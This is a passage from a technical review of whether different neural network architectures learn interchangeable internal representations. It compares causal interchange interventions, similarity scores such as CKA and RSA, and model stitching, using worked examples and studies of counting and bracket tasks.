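# Whether different neural architectures learn interchangeable representations: the evidence from causal interventions

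## What it means for two networks to share a representation

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The people who build the network choose its architecture, the design that fixes how its parts connect. Two networks with quite different architectures can reach the same accuracy on the same task, which raises the question of whether they have learned the same solution. A strict test is to take part of one network's internal state midway through a computation, substitute it for the matching part in the other network, and check whether the other network then behaves as the substituted part implies it should.

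Whether different architectures learn interchangeable representations determines how widely an explanation of one network applies. Researchers usually work out mechanisms in one trained model at a time, often a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. If different architectures arrive at interchangeable states, a mechanism found in a transformer is good evidence about what a recurrent model does on the same task, and a tool that reads or edits one model's states needs only a translation step to work on the other. If they don't, researchers have to find the explanation again for each architecture, and they can't detect this problem from equal test scores.

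### How different architectures carry information

The networks in this report read sequences of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or arbitrary symbols. A network first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each layer then computes a new list from the previous one. Each list is an activation vector, and each number in it is the activation of one neuron. A vector of 128 numbers is a point in a 128-dimensional space, and most directions in that space mix many neurons. The hidden state is the activation vector at one layer and one position in the sequence.

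A recurrent network reads the sequence step by step and keeps a state of fixed size. Writing $h_t$ for the hidden state at step $t$ and $x_t$ for the token, it computes

$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = g(h_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of the next token. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) are two versions of $f$. Both have learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each step, and the LSTM carries two vectors forward where the GRU carries one. In either case the past can affect the future only through the state. If a fact about the earlier tokens is missing from $h_t$, the network has lost it.

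A transformer has no such bottleneck. It computes its prediction from the whole history, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_1, \dots, x_t)$. At each position, an operation called attention computes a weighted mix of vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and the layer adds the result to a running sum called the residual stream. The hidden state at a position is that sum after a given layer. Later positions can use this hidden state, but they can equally well use the tokens themselves.

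State space models, such as the well-known Mamba, are a modern return to the recurrent design. Like a GRU, they carry a fixed-size state from step to step. Their update is linear in the previous state, so the hardware can compute all the steps of a training sequence in parallel, whereas a GRU must compute them one at a time.

### A counting task

A small task illustrates the differences. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained GRUs, LSTMs and small transformers on sequences that begin with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce one response token for each demonstration token, followed by an end marker. No token stands for a number, so the quantity is present only in the structure of the sequence.

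One simple algorithm for this keeps a running count, adding one for each demonstration token, subtracting one for each response token, and stopping when the count returns to zero. It also tracks the phase, which is whether the trigger has appeared yet. Count and phase are causal variables because their values determine what happens next. Another algorithm stores no running count. At every step it assigns +1 to each demonstration token and −1 to each response token in the whole sequence, then adds them up. Both algorithms give the same output on every input, so testing a network's outputs cannot show which one it has learned.

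### Three claims under one name

Saying that two networks share a representation of the count may mean that both contain the same information about it. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict the count from the activation vector. If probes succeed on both networks, the count is readable in both.

A stronger claim is that the two networks arrange their states with similar geometry. For example, the states for counts of 5 and 6 might lie close together in both networks, while the states for 5 and 15 lie far apart. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure this kind of agreement.

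The causal claim is that the two networks' activations play the same causal role, so one can replace the other and still produce the expected behaviour. Probes and geometric scores cannot establish this because they only observe the network as it runs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), notes that seemingly similar representations can still yield different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

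### Intervening on a single network

Testing a representation's causal role requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change an internal activation while the network runs and record the effect on the output. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

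The most useful version here is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and saves part of its activations, then runs it on another input, the target, and overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on this operation and explains it with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ at some internal location and then adds $z$. For the target (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. If the source is (4, 5, 6) and the hypothesis is right, copying the source's activation at that location into the target run should replace 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leave the 3 alone, changing the output to 12.

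If the network and the hypothesised algorithm agree under every such swap, at every location that matters, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description of the network that remains correct when its internal values are changed. To test for this, researchers state an algorithm, look for places in the network that might correspond to its variables, and check the match by swapping.

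Geiger and colleagues also constructed an adding network in which a probe is misleading. Its three hidden units hold $x + y$, $x + y + z$, and $z$, and the output copies the unit that holds the full sum. A probe on the $x + y$ unit reads the partial sum perfectly, but the output gives that unit a weight of zero, so the swap described above would leave the answer at 6. The same problem appeared in a version of the language model BERT that they trained to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Probes for the relation between two noun phrases succeeded at nearly every location tested, but interventions found only a few locations where the network used that relation.

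One hypothesis we could test on the counting task is that a network keeps a running count. The table gives three worked examples from Grant, Goodman and McClelland. Each swap replaces the target's count with the source's and leaves the target's phase unchanged.

| Source so far | Target so far | Target if left alone | Expected after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 demonstrations, trigger, 1 response (count 1) | 3 demonstrations, trigger, 1 response (count 2) | 2 more responses, then end | 1 more response, then end |
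| 3 demonstrations (count 3) | 1 demonstration, trigger, 1 response (count 0) | end at once | 3 more responses, then end |
| 2 demonstrations, trigger, 2 responses (count 0) | 1 demonstration (count 1), with one more and the trigger to follow | 2 responses, then end | 1 response, then end |

The second row is the most demanding case because the source is still in the demonstration phase, while the target must keep responding, now with three responses to make. A swap that transferred the phase as well as the count would fail.

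Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network does what the algorithm predicts. Some swaps should change nothing, for instance when source and target happen to have the same count, so even useless swaps score a little above zero. The unit of scoring also varies. In the counting experiments, a trial passes only if every remaining response token and the end marker are correct, while some work on language models scores token by token, which is more lenient. IIA can only be measured against an algorithm that someone has proposed, and according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), there is currently no systematic method for choosing which candidates to test.

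### Same information, same geometry, different role

Suppose a GRU keeps a running count, while a transformer recomputes the count from scratch at each step. Both have received ten demonstration tokens and the trigger, and both have produced four responses, so six remain. The transformer's attention has just computed this number, which is now present in the hidden state at the current position. A probe can decode it there, as it can in the GRU. If the states for successive counts also line up in order in both networks, then the geometry agrees as well.

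If we replace the hidden state in each network with one from a moment when the count was 2, the GRU produces two more responses and stops, because it has no other record of the past. The transformer produces its next response, and at the following position it attends again to the ten demonstration tokens and the five responses still in the input. It computes a count of 5, as it would have without the replacement, and continues to the original end. The count in its original hidden state was correct and readable, but no later computation depended on it.

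That transformer is an idealisation, but trained transformers behave much like it. When Grant and colleagues replaced the entire hidden state after the first layer of their two-layer transformers, the output still followed the original sequence in 96.4% of trials. They call such solutions anti-Markovian because they do not rely on a state that accumulates from step to step. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares GRUs with transformers directly. Swaps between their hidden states mostly failed, while RSA and CKA gave values that Grant thinks may overestimate the similarity. The difference between geometric similarity and causal role therefore matters in practice when comparing these two architectures.

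### What the verdict depends on

We can't say whether two networks are interchangeable until we specify the task, the layer, the part to exchange and the kind of map allowed to translate between them.

The task affects the result even when the architecture stays the same. With the same method, Grant and colleagues obtained an IIA of 0.95 for the count in GRUs trained on the task above, but 0.37 in GRUs trained on a variant that uses one token type for both demonstration and response. A result about GRUs and transformers on one task is therefore weak evidence about the two architectures in general.

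In Grant's experiments, the embeddings of a GRU and a transformer were interchangeable, but their hidden states were not. This makes sense because the embedding layer encodes only which token the network received, and the two architectures begin to differ after that, when they combine tokens.

It matters which part of the hidden state is exchanged, because networks spread their variables over many neurons. In one LSTM with 20 neurons in its hidden state, two visibly tracked the count, but swapping those two gave an IIA of only 0.399. Exchanging the whole vector also transfers everything else it contains, including the behavioural null space (the directions in which a change does not affect the output), so it cannot show that the count in particular plays the same role in both networks.

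*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect of the map with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs are both true. The network adds its two hidden units, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is positive. For the target input (false, true), the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2 and the answer is "false". For the source input (true, true), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which gives 0.08 and "true". Copying the source's first input into the target should change the answer to "true". But if one copies the first hidden unit instead, the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the answer is still "false". This is because the weights in effect rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit contains some of both. If one reverses the rotation, swaps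 the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the same network, with its weights unchanged, answers "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for one network, and model alignment search (MAS) extends the idea to two or more. When Grant and colleagues allowed any invertible linear map instead of only rotations, the score of 0.37 above rose to 0.99. But a different counting algorithm, which keeps separate tallies for demonstrations and responses, then fitted the same networks almost as well. Both methods therefore need a limit on the map, since a more flexible map can find structure that a rigid one misses but makes a high score weaker evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

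### The seed baseline

Two GRUs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn to encode the count in different directions of their activation space, and can have different leftover activity in the null space. Any two networks are therefore likely to differ somewhat, even if they have the same design. A comparison between architectures means little without knowing how much networks of the same architecture differ from each other.

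That figure comes from the seed baseline, which applies the same measure, at the same layer and with the same kind of map, to pairs of networks that share an architecture and differ only in seed. If swaps between two GRUs succeed 95% of the time and swaps between a GRU and a transformer 20% of the time (figures chosen only for illustration), the architecture is a plausible cause of the difference. If swaps between two GRUs also succeed only 20% of the time, the map or the training may be at fault, and we can't conclude anything about transformers from the comparison. Grant found a similar problem with RSA, which gave a low similarity for the embeddings of GRUs that differed only in seed, even though swaps between those embeddings worked well. The RSA score between a GRU and a transformer was equally low, and a reader who saw only that score would have blamed the architecture.

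## Evidence from similarity scores, without intervention

Most comparisons between networks measure similarity without intervening on either one. The researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records their activation vectors, and computes a score for how similar the two sets of vectors are. This requires no hypothesis about the algorithm and no extra training, so it is practical for comparing dozens of models at once. The best-known claim that different networks converge on one representation is based on such scores.

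### How RSA and CKA work

Neurons in two networks rarely match one to one, and the networks may not even have the same number of them. RSA and CKA avoid the problem by comparing relations between inputs. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the two networks' activation vectors for input $i$. RSA, which comes from neuroscience, measures how far apart each pair of inputs lies within each network, then correlates the two lists of distances:

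$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)$$

Versions of RSA differ in their choice of distance and correlation. The example below uses Euclidean distance and Pearson correlation.

CKA uses dot products instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. Stack the vectors into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

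$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared overlap between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. This linear version is the usual one.

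Rotating a network's activation space or multiplying all its activations by a constant changes neither score. This is useful because the same network trained from two random seeds can put the same information in different directions. But stretching one direction more than another can change both scores.

Here are three made-up networks, each with two neurons, and their states for counts of 1 to 4.

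| Network | States for counts 1, 2, 3, 4 | CKA with A | RSA with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, −6), (0, −2), (0, 2), (0, 6) | 1 | 1 |
| C | (−3, 3), (−1, −3), (1, −3), (3, 3) | 0.49 | 0.38 |

B is A rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size, so both scores are perfect. C's first neuron encodes the count exactly as A's does, but its second neuron also separates the outer counts from the middle ones. If A and C both compute their answer by adding 5 to the first neuron's value and halving the result, they agree on every input, and swapping their first neurons works perfectly. The scores for A and C are low only because C's second neuron, which doesn't affect the output, varies more than its first.

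A network D could have exactly the same states as C but an output that depends only on the second neuron. The CKA between C and D would be 1, even though overwriting the first neuron would change C's answer and never D's.

### Why geometry and function come apart

The same thing can happen in any network with spare freedom in its weights, and the simplest place to see it is a linear network with one hidden layer:

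$$h = W_1x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2h = W_2W_1x$$

Replacing $W_1$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2A^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the output identical for every input but changes the hidden state from $h$ to $Ah$. CKA between the original and new hidden states stays at 1 if $A$ is a rotation, but can fall if $A$ stretches some directions more than others. Adding to $W_1$ any matrix $N$ for which $W_2N = 0$ also preserves the output, because the added activity lies in the behavioural null space, as in network C. Conversely, changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ fixed can make the network compute a different function without changing the hidden states or their similarity score. *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this separation of representation from function in deep linear networks.

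So a low score doesn't rule out interchangeability, because the matrix $A$ translates one network's hidden states into the other's without error, and a swap using it would succeed. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a swap will work, as the failed swaps between Grant's counting GRUs and transformers illustrate.

Some similarity scores are unchanged by any invertible linear map. One is canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the linear combinations of neurons that correlate best across the two networks. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any such score is useless once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because it then gives all full-rank representations the same value. They also tested scores on ten convolutional networks (a standard design for images) that differed only in seed. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of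 another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, while the CCA variants they tried did so between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time.

CKA's success has a cost, which shows when the formula is written in terms of principal components, the directions along which the states vary most:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda^X_i\lambda^Y_j\,\langle u^X_i,u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda^Y_j)^2}}$$

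Each $\lambda$ is proportional to the variance along one component, and each $u$ describes how the inputs are spread along it. Agreement on a high-variance component therefore counts for far more than agreement on one with a hundredth of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained to sort images into ten classes shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions in the last layer before the output. The networks could differ outside that subspace with little effect on the score.

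This is a problem for causal questions because a variable can have low variance and still control the output if later weights amplify it. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that learned representations can be biased towards some features over others, which distorts what analysing them suggests about the computation. Superposition, in which several features share overlapping neuron directions, is another source of distortion, according to *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026).

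### Recurrent architectures compared in 2019

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found this gap between geometry and function early on, in a comparison of recurrent networks only. For *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, they trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks from neuroscience. The networks covered four architectures (including GRUs and LSTMs), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, with 30 seeds for each combination.

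One study used SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards low-variance directions, to compare the geometry of networks' representations. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters. In some cases, a trained and an untrained network of the same type scored as more similar than two trained networks of different types. A high score may therefore reflect the networks' design more than what they learned.

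In the second analysis, the researchers looked for fixed points, which are states that the network's update leaves almost unchanged. In one task, the network had to remember the last nonzero signal, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. A typical network stored the eight possible memories as eight stable fixed points, with unstable fixed points in between that route the state from one memory to another. The researchers started the network near each fixed point 100 times, recorded where it ended up, and drew the results as a graph. These graphs were very similar across architectures, even when the geometry differed.

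Comparing fixed points is closer to a causal test than a similarity score is, because it depends on what a network does after its state is displaced. But it tests each network separately, and nobody moved a state from a GRU into an LSTM. The researchers also discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, which makes the remaining ones look somewhat more uniform. The method relies on a state that the network updates by itself, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers.

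### Transformers against recurrent networks

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares two-layer transformers, LSTMs and GRUs of matched capacity on five synthetic tasks drawn from modular arithmetic, formal languages and associative retrieval (looking up the item that goes with a cue). For each pair of architectures, it computes CKA between every pair of layers and averages over eight seeds. It also uses seed baselines, probes and a normalised convergence index, on which higher values mean closer agreement.

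The gap between families was largest on hierarchical tasks, particularly a nested-bracket task called Dyck2. Dyck languages consist of balanced strings of brackets, such as ([{}]), an example from *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026). To predict which closing bracket is allowed next, a network has to track the most recently opened bracket that is still unclosed. On Dyck2, the convergence index was 0.90 between LSTMs and GRUs, but only 0.55 to 0.68 between transformers and the recurrent networks.

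The similarity scores can't show whether the transformer differs from the recurrent networks on nested brackets because of its architecture or because it learned the task less well. The recurrent networks substantially outperformed it under the study's fixed training procedure, and a network that has learned a task should differ from one that has learned it less well, whatever their architectures. A fairer comparison would first match the networks on accuracy, even if that meant training the transformer for longer.

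There is some evidence that poor performance isn't always the reason for weak alignment. Kucukahmetler, Hemmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Empirical Study of Relative Embedding Alignment*, compared networks that forecast periodic, quasi-periodic and chaotic systems. They described each state relative to a set of anchor points, which removes differences of rotation and scale. Recurrent networks aligned with each other, while transformers often aligned weakly but still forecast well. The same may not hold for nested brackets.

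The ICML study also found moderate CKA between architectures when all the models performed near chance. This similarity must come from something other than a shared successful solution, and the study suggests shared heuristics or the structure of the dataset. For instance, two networks might both track the latest symbol and the position in the sequence but fail to track the brackets. They would then arrange the inputs in much the same way, which would produce a moderate CKA score.

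The choice of layers to compare also matters. In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) examined where the state needed for a task becomes readable in transformers, two versions of Mamba, LSTMs and GRUs. On parity (whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones), Mamba, LSTMs and GRUs concentrated the state in late layers, while the transformer built it up gradually. On nested brackets of limited depth, the pattern reversed. Comparing only the final layers could therefore make a difference in where networks store something look like a difference in what they store. Computing CKA for every pair of layers, as the ICML study did, reduces this risk.

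### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The case for convergence comes mainly from much larger models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. Here the shadows are images and text, and a good enough model of either should recover the same underlying structure.

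"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger models are better able to find an optimal representation, if one exists. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Their evidence uses a nearest-neighbour score. For each input, one finds the $k$ inputs whose states are closest to its own in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is this count divided by $k$, averaged over all inputs, and ranges from 0 to 1.

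Among 78 vision models of varied architecture, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Researchers also gave vision models Wikipedia images and language models the matching captions. The better language models matched the vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar.

But the highest agreement between language and vision was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong. It means that, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours are shared. This is far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance among 1,024 inputs, but far short of a common representation.

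They also say that systems built for a single purpose may not converge, because a narrow task allows shortcuts. The small networks in the counting and bracket experiments are systems of this kind. A difference in how a GRU and a small transformer count would therefore not be evidence against the hypothesis, and we can infer little about how small networks count from evidence that supports the hypothesis in large models.

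### How much of the convergence survives

The most damaging criticism is statistical. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that bigger models get higher scores even when their representations have nothing to do with each other. One cause is width. For two sets of independent random vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ dimensions and unit variance, the expected squared size of their cross-covariance over $n$ inputs is

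$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_xd_y}{n-1}$$

which is not zero. If both networks have $d$ neurons and their states are pure Gaussian noise, CKA comes out at roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 128 neurons and 128 inputs that is about 0.5, and with 12,800 inputs it is about 0.01. A CKA of 0.5 might therefore be impressive or worthless, depending on how many inputs went into it.

Model depth also inflates similarity scores when researchers compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest, as they often do. Deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

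To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one network so that its states no longer correspond to those of the other, recompute the score many times, and find the threshold $\tau$ that shuffled scores rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Researchers who report the best pair of layers also have to take the best pair in each shuffle. The team applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The team concludes that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

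*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper builds a global score that ignores distances. It finds the minimum spanning tree in each network (the shortest set of links that connects every input) and counts the links that both trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with model capacity. When the linked inputs also had to be about equally far apart in both networks, agreement weakened and the trend flattened, at both the local and the global scale.

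I find the more convincing account to be that these vision and language models agree on which states are neighbours but mostly not on the distances between them. A rotation preserves every distance, so it could translate all of one model's states into another's only if the two models agreed on distances. Swapping the full states of these models would therefore need a more flexible map, although a rotation might still match them in some smaller subspace.

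Other results cast doubt on the idea that capability drives similarity. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that, in a set of vision models, those most aligned under CKA had the lowest capacity. Its explanation is that small models have no room for idiosyncratic representations, so they rely on the signal that any competent classifier needs. Easy inputs can also make very different networks look the same. In the same paper, differences between architectures became visible when the test images were all dog breeds, so that broad categories no longer helped. In *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, an entry to a model-selection challenge, a mixed set of convolutional networks and vision transformers scored 0.96 on one image set but 0.68 on the challenge's own evaluation.

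*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that covariance-based methods can't determine what a state represents, because a state may vary with several things at once. It also argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis.

### Reading a score against its baselines

Similarity scores are still useful. They take little compute, and CKA's success at matching layers suggests using it to choose which layers are worth a swap experiment. The ICML study recommends reading CKA together with task performance, probe accuracy and seed baselines, and its near-chance result shows why accuracy has to be checked first.

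Similarity scores for trained models are easier to interpret alongside scores for untrained ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models on 800 problems and reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, but 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity was therefore there before training. Kornblith and colleagues compared trained convolutional networks with untrained ones, and found much less similarity than between the early layers of trained networks. That shows that training changed the representations, but not how similar untrained networks are to each other. In the language models, similarity didn't rise with accuracy. Among those without instruction tuning, CKA was 0.962 on the hardest problems, where none of four answers was correct, and 0.827 on the easiest, where all four were.

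Suppose a GRU and a transformer both solve a task and have a CKA of 0.6, close to the scores between different seeds of the same architecture. If untrained or shuffled pairs score 0.1, the two architectures have probably learned similar geometry. But if the untrained pair also scores 0.6, the score is almost no evidence about what they learned.

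## Evidence from joining the layers of two networks

In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained map, then measure how well the joined network performs. This goes further than a similarity score because it makes one network run on another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) used it in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* to ask whether all good networks learn roughly the same representations.

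### How stitching works

Call the network that supplies the early layers the sender, $S$, and the one that supplies the late layers the receiver, $R$. Both have already finished training. The researcher keeps the sender's layers up to layer $i$ and the receiver's layers after layer $j$, freezes all their weights, and inserts a map $T$ that turns a vector of the sender's size into one of the receiver's size. For an input $x$, the joined network computes

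$$R_{>j}\big(T(S_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

Training then adjusts only $T$, usually to reduce the joined network's errors on the task. The outcome is the stitching penalty,

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}} L\big(R_{>j}\circ T\circ S_{\le i}\big) - L(R)$$

where $L$ is the error on the task and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of maps allowed. A penalty near zero means that the receiver does as well with the sender's early layers as with its own.

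The set of allowed maps has to be small. A powerful map could compute the answer itself and pass the receiver whatever activations lead to it, and then any two networks would seem compatible. Most studies therefore allow only an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) and apply the same one at every position of the image or sequence. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in an untrained sender with random weights. The penalty was high, especially at late layers, so their map wasn't performing the missing layers' computation. If all of the receiver's remaining layers were retrained instead, the test might not distinguish a trained sender from a random one. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise suggests using a random sender to measure how much unwanted learning takes place.

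The made-up networks A, C and D from the previous section show how stitching differs from CKA. Although the CKA between A and C is low, a stitch from A into C can copy the first neuron and set the unused second one to zero, and the joined network makes no errors. But a stitch that changes nothing also works perfectly between C and D in both directions, even though their outputs depend on different neurons. A low penalty means that a simple map can extract the information the receiver uses from the sender's activations, but the sender itself may not use that information.

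The penalty also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers from a wide network could improve a narrow one, but not the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that functional similarity therefore requires a good map in each direction.

### Networks trained differently

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in random seed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The pairs included several ResNets (convolutional networks with connections that skip over layers) and a vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches. Replacing one network's early layers with the other's, at any depth, raised the error by no more than about 3 percentage points. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also joined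 convolutional networks from different seeds with one affine layer, in many cases without a significant loss of performance.

Networks with different training objectives were compatible too. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues stitched ResNets trained without labels into one trained with labels, with an accuracy penalty of at most 5 points. In a similar pair on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer. The early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked as well in a ten-class network as that network's own early layers. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved the performance of one trained on 10,000.

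They took these results as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. However, the sender and receiver in these experiments had the same architecture, apart from some changes in width. They warn that stitching different architectures can be tricky and requires choosing the maps carefully.

### Stitching different architectures

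The broadest comparison of architectures covers convolutional networks only. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) took ten networks trained to classify ImageNet images, from a small network for phones to large designs found by automated search. They joined each pair at the last layer before the classifier. They fitted a linear map from one network's activations to the other's by regression over 1.3 million images, without using the labels.

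The median change in accuracy was −1.90% relative to the sender's own accuracy, and the worst was −11.6%. With an untrained sender, accuracy was only about 5%. One ResNet's classifier scored 82.5% with features from PNASNet, a stronger network, compared with 78.7% with the ResNet's own features.

This is weaker evidence than it looks because of where they joined the networks. Each network ends by multiplying its last activation vector by a classifier matrix, $C_S$ for the sender and $C_R$ for the receiver. If the rows of $C_R$ are linearly independent, we can choose

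$$T = C_R^{+}C_S, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad C_R\,T\,s = C_S\,s$$

where $C_R^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C_R$ and $s$ is the sender's activation vector. The joined network then gives exactly the sender's answers, whatever the receiver's own activations look like. McNeely-White and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can be high in this vacuous sense. Their regression never saw the classifiers, so it didn't exploit the loophole directly. But two accurate classifiers must both separate the classes by their last layer, so we learn little from this about the earlier layers, where the architectures do different things.

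Engineers have also joined convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) combined a ResNet-18 with Swin-Ti, a small vision transformer, and reports that the combinations performed well after 30 epochs of training. *ReStNet* (2025) used the same pairing on a small image set and reports accuracy 0.23% higher than Swin-Ti alone, with fewer parameters. *Deep Model Reassembly* (2022) recombined blocks from many pretrained networks and retrained the combined networks for 20 epochs. Its similarity measure tended to group blocks by depth, placing the bottom layers of different networks in the same group.

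This work aims to trade accuracy against compute, as does the more recent *KLAS* (2026). An engineer wants the most accurate hybrid, even if training has to change the networks a lot to produce it. To treat a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer as evidence of shared representations, we would need frozen weights on both sides, a weak map between them, and a measurement of the penalty when the sender is untrained.

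### Late layers in place of early ones

If stitching measures similarity, a layer of the sender should fit one or two layers of the receiver at about the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model Stitching* with 16 small ResNets of 10 to 18 layers. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of networks, they stitched every block of the sender into every block of the receiver.

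A sender layer could be joined to almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, with accuracy near 90%. Even activations from near the end of one network could enter near the start of another, whose remaining layers then processed an image the sender had almost finished classifying. Untrained networks mostly gave low accuracy, so the map alone doesn't explain these results.

Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. Late layers may keep enough information for the receiver to start again, especially since the map only needs to pass on the class. Or, in what they call the hacking hypothesis, the map may produce activations unlike any the receiver normally has, which still happen to lead to the right answer. They found that the stitched activations typically differed more from the receiver's usual ones than the output of a map trained to copy them did, but not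 consistently enough to decide between the explanations.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for hacking. They compared the usual training method, task loss matching, with direct matching, which ignores the task and makes the translated activations as close as possible to the receiver's own:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\,\big\lVert T(S_{\le i}(x)) - R_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert$$

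For an affine map, this is a least-squares problem that needs no labels. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had applied to CKA. They ran it between seeds and within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The table shows how often each method picked the correct layer.

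| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve. With task loss matching, a different layer often scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer itself did. The map had started from the direct-matching solution, so training on the task had moved it away from a correct answer.

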